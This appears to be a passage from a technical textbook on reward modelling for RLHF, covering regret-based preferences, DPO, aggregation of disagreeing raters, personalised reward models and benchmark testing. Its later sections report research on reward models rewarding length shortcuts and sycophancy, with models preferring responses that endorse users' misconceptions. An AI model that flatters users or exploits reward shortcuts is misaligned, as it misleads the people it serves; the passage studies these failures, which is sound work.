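$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

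V* is the total reward an agent can still earn from a state if it acts optimally from then on. If an agent loses a point per step and starts three steps from its goal, V* is −3. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. But the first clip ends one step from the goal and has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0, while the second ends five steps away and has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4. If the difference in regret replaces the score gap in the logistic function, the model predicts that 98% of raters will choose the first clip.

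Luck also affects comparisons differently under the two accounts. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. A rater who always prefers the larger reward ranks winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11, so these comparisons don't reveal whether it is worth taking. A rater who judges decisions prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe action when it is 9, even after seeing a lucky win.

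Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always contain enough information to recover the best policies, while those based on summed reward sometimes don't. They also collected human judgements in a simple delivery game, where the regret model predicted the judgements better than the summed-reward model and led to policies that better matched people's interests. One game isn't enough to show how people judge in general. The regret model also assumes that raters recognise the best action when they see it, but a patient, for example, may not know what a good doctor would have said.

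*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people do judge by regret, ordinary reward models learn an approximation of the optimal advantage instead of reward. The optimal advantage is the negative of an action's regret. It resembles the advantage in the COACH algorithm, but it compares an action with the best one available instead of with what the learner usually does. Using the exact optimal advantage as a reward still leads to the best policies, which may explain why the usual method works as well as it does. However, errors in the fitted version can change the result in tasks where an agent can revisit the same state repeatedly.

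The two accounts predict the same choices when a single response ends the conversation, because the responses being compared start from the same prompt and nothing follows them. They differ in longer conversations, where the model might first ask how often the patient takes ibuprofen. That question is worth little on its own but leads to better advice. A rater who judges it as a decision has already taken the rest of the conversation into account, so training can favour the highest-scoring reply at each turn without adding up scores from later turns.

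### The reward implied by DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for π*, the best policy under the RLHF objective, which reweights the reference policy by the exponential of r/β. Here β is the weight of the KL penalty again. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

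Any policy π can therefore be read as the best response to some reward. Z(x) would be impossible to calculate in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model ignores any constant that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

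Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives the preferred letter a log-probability of −50 and the rejected letter −48. After some training, the policy gives them −46 and −50. The implied rewards are 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2. The gap of 0.6 gives a probability of 0.65 and a loss of 0.44, down from 0.69 at the start, when the policy and the reference were identical.

The loss would be the same if the policy gave the letters log-probabilities of −54 and −58. Both letters would then be less likely than under the reference policy. The lost probability would go to responses that may not appear in the data, and the comparisons don't show whether those responses are good.

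DPO's main advantage is simplicity. Training resembles ordinary supervised learning, with no second network to fit and no need to generate and score new responses. DPO also avoids the errors that a reinforcement-learning algorithm can add when it searches for high scores. Errors in the comparisons or in the Bradley–Terry model still affect it, including those caused by limited attention and conflicting preferences.

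A separate reward model can score responses that the policy generates during training, including responses to prompts without human labels, as in the last stage of InstructGPT's training. DPO in its basic form learns only from the responses in the dataset, even after the policy starts generating quite different ones. Developers can also test a separate reward model before using it, transform its scores, combine it with other rewards and use it to train several policies.

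The reward implied by DPO can also score new responses, but this requires the probabilities from both the policy and the reference policy, and the accuracy of the scores is uncertain. In one dialogue experiment by Hong and colleagues, the DPO version of Llama 2 7B that Claude 2 judged best ranked only 54% of held-out human comparisons correctly. Its responses beat the supervised model's 53% of the time. The researchers chose that version for its responses, not its ranking, and the model was small by current standards, so a carefully tuned one may do better. But a developer who needs scores for other purposes should test the implied reward as thoroughly as any other reward model.

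## Fitting reward models when people disagree

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, even if the raters wanted different things. If the data don't record who made each judgement or why, training has to combine the judgements. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the resulting scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each response beats the others. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average benefit, and even from what most raters prefer.

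### How one score combines different rankings

Suppose a developer has three summaries of an article, and 60% of raters rank them A, B, C while the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each summary in the left column beats the others.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

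B has the highest total, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. If the developer removes C, A has the higher total, with 0.6 to B's 0.4.

The Bradley–Terry loss gives the same order. Write p(a, b) for the share of raters who prefer a to b. The loss is at its minimum when its derivative with respect to every score is zero, which means that for each response a

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

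The right side is the response's total in the table. If we add σ(0) = ½ to the left side for the response's comparison with itself, the left side becomes the same increasing function of the response's own score for every response. A response with a higher total therefore has a higher score. In this example, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so the model predicts that 58% of raters will choose B over A, when only 40% do.

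The same effect explains the earlier example in which raters overlooked the advantages of the best response. The best response won 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two, so its win rates add up to 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20, while the second-best response's add up to 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a model flexible enough to fit any scores. In practice, how often each pair is compared depends on which responses the developer generates. If most comparisons are between A and B and few involve C, A gets the highest score. The order of two good summaries can therefore depend on how often raters saw a third, bad one.

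Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B loses points and A can win. In this example, A wins if slightly more than a third of them do this. Hired raters may have little interest in the outcome, but users who give feedback on a political topic might care enough to lie.

### A mild majority and an intense minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Some students would benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. The others would find the information slightly annoying.

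Suppose 80% of the students lose 1 point of benefit each if the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20%, who are low-income, gain 20 points each. The average benefit is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so the chatbot should mention it. But 80% of the comparisons favour the response that leaves it out, and the reward model gives that response a score about 1.39 higher. The scores would be the same if the low-income students gained 2,000 points each.

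Borda count ignores these amounts because it uses only each person's ranking. A response's Borda count equals the average percentile at which people rank it among all the alternatives, and a percentile can't exceed 100 however much someone benefits. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Borda count does give that order if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, as ordinary slips of attention might. It can give a different order when the variation depends on the response, as it does with the Pell Grant.

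### Predicting a spread of scores

If the developer doesn't know who made each choice, the reward model can still predict a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, each response has a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, and

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters will choose the response with the higher mean. If both standard deviations are 2, it predicts 64%.

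Another version gives a probability to each of several score levels. It can fit the three summaries exactly by giving A the top level with probability 0.6 and the bottom level with probability 0.4, and placing B and C in between, with B above C. This fit identifies A as the summary that divides people, but the comparisons don't determine where B and C belong between the extremes. On a scale from 1 to 10, A's average is 6.4. Placing B at 3 and C at 2 fits the data perfectly and puts A first on average, but placing them at 9 and 8 fits just as well and puts B first.

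The main experiment used a dataset of conversations from Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the response pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and the reward models' training data didn't show which criterion applied to each pair. The researchers tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above a safe one. They also measured how often the models matched people's judgments of helpfulness on harmless prompts.

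| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, using the 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
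| Score levels, using the 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution, which lowers the score of any response that some raters would probably reject. When the researchers used the mean instead, both new models did worse than the ordinary one, so predicting a spread didn't help by itself.

The spread also helped detect the mixture of labels. The researchers calculated what share of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response. For the mean-and-standard-deviation model, this share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both. A developer who sees such a drop after merging two datasets should check whether the two sets of raters had different instructions.

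Using a low percentile is a crude form of caution, however. It penalises instructions for making a weapon, but also a poem that a third of readers dislike. It could penalise the Pell Grant information too, because students disagree about it. Because the choices are anonymous, a wide spread doesn't reveal whether raters have lasting disagreements or just waver.

### Fixing the scale of the spread

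Another problem with the formula using means and standard deviations is that doubling all of them, or adding a constant to every mean, leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale with two extra labels per response, called anchors. They record whether the response reaches a low threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂, which might stand for "acceptable" and "good".

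Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a response reaches the two thresholds, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1. If 98% of people find a response at least acceptable and 2% find it good, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.24. If 60% find it at least acceptable and 40% find it good, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is about 2. People disagree far more about the second response, which you couldn't tell from the mean alone.

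Fang and colleagues trained models on four datasets with several judgements per pair. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref, the versions with anchors scored between 78.4% and 82.1% on the RewardBench test, compared with 71.7% for the Bradley–Terry model and 73.2% for the version without anchors. The gain was less consistent on the PPE-Preference test, which uses human votes. One anchored version scored 58.2% there, below the 59.3% of the Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data.

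The anchor labels come from scores that another reward model or a language model gave each response, not from the raters. They reflect that model's estimate of quality but contain little information about how much people disagree. The baselines didn't have these labels, so some of the improvement may come from learning a stronger model's scores. Training a Bradley–Terry model on the same labels would help test this. Asking several people whether each response is acceptable or good would also bring the experiment closer to the theory.

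*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses ratings from 1 to 9 instead of a normal distribution. The language model reads a prompt and a response, and the method takes the probabilities it gives to the digits 1 to 9 as the next token. If p_a(i) is the probability of rating i for response a, then

$$P(a\succ b)=\sum_{i=1}^{9}p_a(i)\sum_{j<i}p_b(j)$$

Training raises this probability for the response the rater chose. The reward is the average rating. With the same 32-billion-parameter model, replacing this loss with the Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points across the benchmarks. An extended version of the method also uses labels for good, normal and bad responses. On RewardBench, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 26.7 points for the original language model, 10.6 after the basic method and 5.2 with the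 quality labels.

A distribution over nine ratings can have two peaks, one for people who love a response and another for people who hate it. The paper presents this as a way to capture disagreement, but its main experiments test accuracy and confidence and don't compare the predicted distributions with ratings from a varied group of people. It is therefore unclear whether the peaks would match real groups who love or hate the response.

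### Separate reward models for groups

A developer who knows which comparisons came from the same person can look for groups of people with similar preferences, even without names or personal details. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) starts with a reward model for each group. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, then refits each model on the comparisons from its raters. It repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

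They then train one policy for everyone, with the objective

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where r_u is the reward model for group u. At each step the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise it.

To show why a single reward model is not enough, one study used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences. It varied the ratio of the groups in the training data and measured how accurately the model predicted each group's choices.

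| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the data mixed the two groups 10:1, the model got the minority's preferences backwards more than half the time. When the researchers mixed the groups equally, their method put every simulated rater in the correct group after four rounds. In one of three experiments, the resulting policy beat the original language model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A policy trained with a single reward model on the 10:1 data won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time. The other two experiments had similar results. But the tests used only 50 prompts, so each figure could be off by about 14 points. GPT-4 also judged the responses as well as simulating the raters.

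The main difficulty is deciding which group is worst off. Comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to an added constant, which doesn't matter with one model but does when training compares several. Suppose the first group of raters gives summaries A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the second group gives them 0, 2 and 1. Ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy under the max-min objective produces A a third of the time and B the rest, and both groups get an average of 1.33. Adding 3 to all of the second group's scores fits that group's choices equally well, but the first group then always counts as worse off, so the best policy produces A every time.

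The developer can again subtract the reference policy's average score, separately for each group, so that the objective compares improvements over that policy. The developer still has to account for differences in scale between groups, because a group whose members choose more consistently gets larger gaps between its scores.

The developer also has to choose the number of groups. Two was correct in these experiments because the researchers had created two. With real people, the method may merge a third group into the others or split a continuous range of tastes at an arbitrary point. It can also find groups that have nothing to do with values. In the headache example, raters who stop reading before the ibuprofen warning would form a consistent group, and the max-min objective might then train the policy to please them.

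### A reward model for each person

Fitting a whole network to one user's comparisons would need far more data than most users provide. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, reduce what the model must learn about each person by sharing most of it. A network calculates K basic scores for every response, and each person i has K weights that are at least zero and add up to one:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,R_k(x,y)$$

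Training fits the basic scores R_k and the weights of all known users together, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For a new user, it keeps the basic scores fixed and fits only that user's weights.

Suppose the two basic scores in the headache example measure comfort and completeness. The kind answer gets 3 for comfort and 0 for completeness, and the careful answer gets 1 and 2.5. A patient with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the kind answer 2.4 and the careful one 1.3. A doctor with the weights reversed gives them 0.6 and 2.2. In practice the basic scores have no names, and someone would have to read many responses to guess what each one measures. This design is called low-rank because a few basic scores generate everyone's preferences.

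Other designs learn about a person in different ways. In variational preference learning, as Bose and colleagues describe it, an encoder network turns a person's past comparisons into a short list of numbers, and the reward model reads those numbers along with the response:

$$r_i(x,y)=R\big(e(x,y),\,Q(D_i)\big)$$

Here D_i is the person's set of comparisons, Q is the encoder and e(x, y) represents the prompt and response. This can capture preferences that a weighted sum can't. But Bose and colleagues, who propose a rival method, object that it needs a lot of data per user.

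Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, instead use known facts about the person, such as age and education. Writing c for a list of these facts and φ(x, y) for the features of a prompt and response, the reward is

$$r(c,x,y)=c^{\top}\Theta\,\phi(x,y)$$

where Θ is a matrix that links personal facts to features of the text. With 50 facts and 4,096 text features, Θ has 204,800 entries. If it has rank 5, about 20,700 numbers are enough to describe it, and the error bound in the paper suggests that about a tenth as much data would be needed for the same accuracy. This helps with new users, who may have made no comparisons at all. But two people with the same recorded facts always get the same rewards, so the method can turn a statistical difference between age groups into an assumption about everyone of a certain age.

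Too little data per person remains a problem for all these methods. Someone with no preference about length has a 17% chance of choosing the shorter response in at least seven of ten comparisons, so ten comparisons can't reliably show even one simple taste. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tries to make better use of such small samples. It also gives each person a weighted sum of basic scores, but it learns a good starting point for the weights. During training, it fits the weights to a few of a user's comparisons, tests them on others from the same user, and adjusts the starting point and the basic scores to improve the result. A new user's weights then need only small adjustments. When the user has made few comparisons, however, the weights stay close to the starting point, which reflects the users in the training data.

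Reward models still often misjudge what a particular user prefers. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether they can recognise responses that suit a particular user, the best general model, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain. Larger models weren't reliably better, as a 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model did worse than the 7-billion version in all three domains. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that small reward models trained to judge personalised responses reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. This correlation may understate what is possible, because the ratings combined the judgements of trained annotators who agreed with one another only moderately.

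A personal reward model can also harm users by fitting their preferences too well. If the patient with the headache keeps choosing comforting answers, the model increases the weight on comfort, and the policy learns to withhold frightening facts from the person who most needs to hear them. Testing how well the model predicts the user's own choices can't reveal this failure, because the user would choose the comforting answer. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed how user approval can favour flattery even without personal reward models. A developer could reduce the risk by limiting personal weights to things like length, format and tone, and using a shared reward for accuracy and safety.

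### Adapting to context and examples

Sometimes the missing context can be added to the reward model's input. The model then learns r(x, y, c), where c might specify that raters judged harmlessness or that the reader is a nurse. If c identifies the raters' group, the model can fit the preferences over the three summaries, because each group ranks them consistently. Written descriptions of what raters wanted helped in the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiments, but they work only if they include the context that affected the raters' judgments.

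Examples can supply information that people can't put into words. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict a person's choice from several of their other choices. The network adapts to these examples without further training. The researchers wanted it to work even for people whose preferences were unlike any in the training data.

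They analysed a simplified transformer with one layer. Let d be the difference between the features of two responses, and let z be +1 if the person chose the first and −1 if they chose the second. The network averages z times d over the examples and multiplies the average by a fixed matrix U to predict the log-odds of a new choice:

$$\hat\ell=\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}z_l\,d_l\Big)^{\!\top}U\,d_{\text{new}}$$

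But this average doesn't grow in proportion to the strength of a preference. For example, when two responses differ only by one step of brevity, someone whose preference for brevity has strength 1 chooses the shorter one 73% of the time, which gives an average of 0.46. Someone with strength 4 chooses it 98% of the time, which gives an average of 0.96. The second preference is four times as strong, but its average is only about twice as large. A fixed U that is right for the first person therefore gives an estimate of 2.1 for the second person's strength. If the second person values each step of warmth at 1, they will usually give up three steps of warmth for one step of brevity, since 4 is more than 3. The model predicts that they will usually keep the warmth, because its estimate for the step of brevity is only 2.1.

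Response times can correct this distortion if people decide in a particular way. Sun and colleagues assume that evidence for one response builds up at a rate v, equal to the difference in reward, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. Strong preferences then lead to faster choices. The average choice and the average time t are

$$\mathbb{E}[z]=\tanh\!\left(\frac{v}{2}\right),\qquad \mathbb{E}[t]=\frac{1}{2v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{v}{2}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}=2v$$

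For preference strengths of 1 and 4, the average choices are 0.46 and 0.96, and the average times are 0.23 and 0.12. Dividing average choice by average time gives 2 and 8, so a preference four times as strong now gives a signal four times as large. A fixed matrix can decode that signal for anyone, including people unlike those in the training data.

The researchers conclude that adapting to unfamiliar people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only the one-layer network. In their own setup, ordinary logistic regression could recover a person's preferences from enough varied choices, so the choices contain the necessary information even though the one-layer network can't extract it. Response times make those preferences identifiable for that network, and they may also help other models when examples are few.

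The experiments do show a benefit with a larger network. The table gives the accuracy of a version of GPT-2 on simulated people and on 42 real participants who chose between gambles for food. The results for the real participants are with 16 example choices.

| Data | People tested | Choices only | With response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Similar to training | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated | Unlike training | 69.4% | 87.5% |
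| Food choices | Similar to training | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Food choices | Unlike training | 63.1% | 70.5% |

With only four examples, response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar participants from 58.1% to 60.5%. The food experiment also used features taken from each participant's own ratings of the foods, which is more information than a chatbot developer would usually have. The theory averages choices and times over several people with identical preferences, so it again requires finding groups of such people.

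Choosing between chatbot responses takes longer mostly because there is more to read. A developer would have to separate the time spent deciding from the time spent reading. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be hard to collect reliably and suggest looking for other signals.

### Who should count

These methods can show how people disagree, but a developer still has to decide what a policy should do about it.

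Maximising average benefit counts everyone's gains and losses in proportion to their size, so the chatbot would mention the Pell Grant. But comparisons don't show how large these gains and losses are, and people asked how much they care may exaggerate to get their way. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that favouring the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose a max-min objective, which chooses the policy that does best for the worst-off group. They prove that the gap between a single-reward policy and the best policy for a group tends to widen as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive, so a group that will always be outvoted has good reason to want a different rule. But the max-min objective would choose a policy that gives two groups 1.1 points each over one that gives them 5 and 1. It also depends on how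 the developer divides people, since dividing them finely enough makes the worst-off group a single person with unusual tastes. A less extreme option is a weighted average across groups, with the weights fixed in advance. This can give a small group more than its share of influence without giving it complete priority. *MPO* (2025) shows that the max-min objective is what results if the weights instead always shift to whichever group is doing worst.

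Personal models avoid many of these trade-offs. If one user likes short answers and another likes long ones, each can get what they prefer. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* argues that the user should ideally be the judge of a personalised response. But a response can also affect other people, such as the recipient of a condolence letter or those who might be harmed if the model helps with a dangerous request. The developer must also choose one default for all new users, because the model hasn't learned anything about them yet.

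Supporters of explicit voting rules point out that RLHF already uses a voting rule. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), every method of learning from preferences is a rule for making collective decisions, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. A developer who states the rule can at least defend it and test how it behaves. For example, they could require the policy to favour a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Among the three summaries, A is the Condorcet winner. Someone could reasonably defend Borda count instead, because no rater puts B last, while 40% put A last.

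Voting rules also have limits. There may be no Condorcet winner, and a majority vote would still leave out the Pell Grant. An election also has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can write endless responses, and the model changes as developers collect more data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* credits this objection to Dai and Fleisig. People could vote on general principles instead of individual responses, but somebody would still have to interpret those principles for each new prompt.

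A developer can use different rules for different kinds of disagreement. Length and tone can follow each user's preferences. Evidence, rather than a vote, should settle whether frequent ibuprofen can prolong headaches. Refusals affect other people, so they need a shared rule, which the developer should state. Whether to mention the Pell Grant is harder to decide, because the chatbot may not know a new user's income. Even so, it could mention the grant in one sentence and offer to explain more, which would take the other students a few seconds to read.

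## Testing a reward model and recognising over-optimisation

A fitted reward model may misapply whatever rule a developer uses to combine people's preferences, and training will then push the policy towards responses that the model wrongly scores highly. Tests on fixed responses take little compute, so they come first. Developers also need to monitor the training run, because the policy will soon write responses unlike any in the tests.

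### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The first test measures how often the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score on comparisons that the developer kept out of training. It is best to hold out whole prompts, because pairs from one ranking share responses, and a model trained on some of those pairs may have memorised responses that appear in the others.

No reward model can score perfectly when raters disagree, because even the best possible model can only pick the more popular response in each pair. If raters agree 72% of the time, as in OpenAI's summarisation data, the best possible accuracy on single votes is between 72% and 83%. It is 83% if every pair splits 83–17, and 72% if raters are unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly split on the rest.

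An accuracy of 70% could therefore be close to the best possible or well below it. Collecting several votes on each of a few hundred test pairs would narrow the range. An accuracy above the range suggests that test data leaked into training. The developer should also try a trivial rule, such as always choosing the longer response, to see how much of the accuracy requires understanding the text.

### Benchmarks

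Benchmarks let developers compare reward models that different teams trained on different data. The first widely used one was RewardBench, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among its top models, those with higher scores tended to produce worse results after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. In most of the benchmark, the reward model scores four responses and must give the only correct one the highest score, so random guessing scores 25%.

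The final score is the average over six domains, which are maths, safety, factuality, precise instructions, focus and ties. Factuality tests whether the model detects invented facts, precise instructions covers constraints such as answering without the letter u, and focus tests whether a response stays on topic. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The model should score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than any difference between the scores of two right answers.

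| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | Claude Opus 4 as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

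Researchers were still using RewardBench 2 in mid-2026. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports a score of 85.0 for its judge, built on the 27-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.5, and 82.9 for a version with a larger model. Because some domains have so few prompts, the average has a margin of error of about two points, so the judge's lead over Skywork's 84.1 is weak evidence that it is better. Differences within a domain can be much larger. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a method that grades responses against learned criteria, scored higher than a Skywork model on precise instructions (81.9 to 64.1) but lower on safety (72.4 to 96.7). A developer should choose a reward model by its scores in the domains that matter for the product.

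### From benchmark score to trained policy

Malik and colleagues tested how well their benchmark scores predict a reward model's performance in two uses. The simpler use is best-of-n sampling, in which a policy generates n responses and the reward model selects one. They used an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model to generate 16 responses to each question from seven standard tests, then had each of 113 reward models select one response per question. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87.

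Benchmark scores predicted much less about the results of PPO training, which Malik and colleagues ran with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a version trained with DPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse because they had started from a different model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the training recipe of a good reward model instead of downloading the model. They kept the best checkpoint from each run, so their results don't show which policies would have deteriorated with more training.

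Other benchmarks are reported to predict downstream results better, but the evidence is weak. *PRMB* (2026), which uses long counselling conversations, reports a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The reported p-values correspond to only nine reward models, far too few to distinguish the two correlations. *Personalized RewardBench* makes a similar claim for personal preferences. For judges that explain their verdicts, *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of 0.37 between accuracy and results after RLHF, and 0.95 when a verdict counted as correct only if the reasons were also right. Checking the reasons is a promising idea, but the judges' accuracies on that test all lay between 73% and 76%, too narrow a range to test properly whether accuracy alone predicts results.

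### Length, format and flattery

A reward model can score well on average while relying on shortcuts, which are features that often accompany good responses without making them good. For example, raters often prefer longer responses because they contain more information. Length is easier for a network to detect than an error about ibuprofen, which takes medical knowledge to recognise. When the network can't detect the real reason for a choice, it can still reduce its loss by rewarding any feature that preferred responses tend to have. If the longer response wins 55% of the time and the network can detect no other difference, the best-fitting difference in reward is log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 in favour of the longer response.

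A reward gap of 0.2 in favour of the longer version hardly matters on a test set, where any clear difference in quality outweighs it, but it matters a great deal in training. With a KL penalty weight of 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used, the best policy multiplies the odds of writing the longer version by exp(0.2/0.05) ≈ 55. If the two versions were equally likely before training, the longer one now has a probability of 98% and the shorter one 2%.

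Developers can measure such a shortcut with controlled edits. They change only a response's length, format or agreement with the user, then record how much the score moves and how often the preferred response changes. In the headache example, one edit might repeat a sentence of answer B in other words, another might turn the answer into bullet points, and a third might open by praising the patient's guess that stress is the cause. It also helps to include a harmful edit, such as deleting the ibuprofen warning. If padding raises the score by 0.4 and deleting the warning lowers it by 0.1, training will favour a longer answer without the warning.

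*RM-Bench* (2024) applies this idea on a large scale. It pairs correct responses with subtly wrong ones, each in several styles, and in the hard pairs the wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reprints scores for published models. Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter model got 88.9% of easy pairs right but only 42.1% of hard ones, which is worse than chance. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model got 97.0% of easy pairs and 86.5% of hard ones right. Better comparison data evidently helped a lot, though the base model changed too.

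Flattery is harder to remove because it affects the raters as well. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed about 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response raters preferred. They also tested Claude 2's reward model on responses to common misconceptions. It preferred a response that endorsed the misconception to a plain correction 95% of the time. For almost half of the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the flattering response even to a fuller, more helpful correction. People sometimes chose the flattering response too, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still have rewarded some flattery. The problem reached ChatGPT's users in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

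### Reducing a shortcut

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use controlled edits during training. Simple rules remove formatting, padding or stock phrases from the chosen response, and the current reward model scores both versions. If Δ is the average change in the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and F is the share of edits that reverse the model's preference, the pair's weight in the loss is

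$$w=\max\big(0.1,\;1-(\Delta+\mu F)\big)$$

where μ sets the cost of a reversal. Suppose the gap is 1.5 and falls to 0.9 without the bullet points. The preference survives, Δ is 0.6, and the pair counts for 0.4 of an ordinary one.

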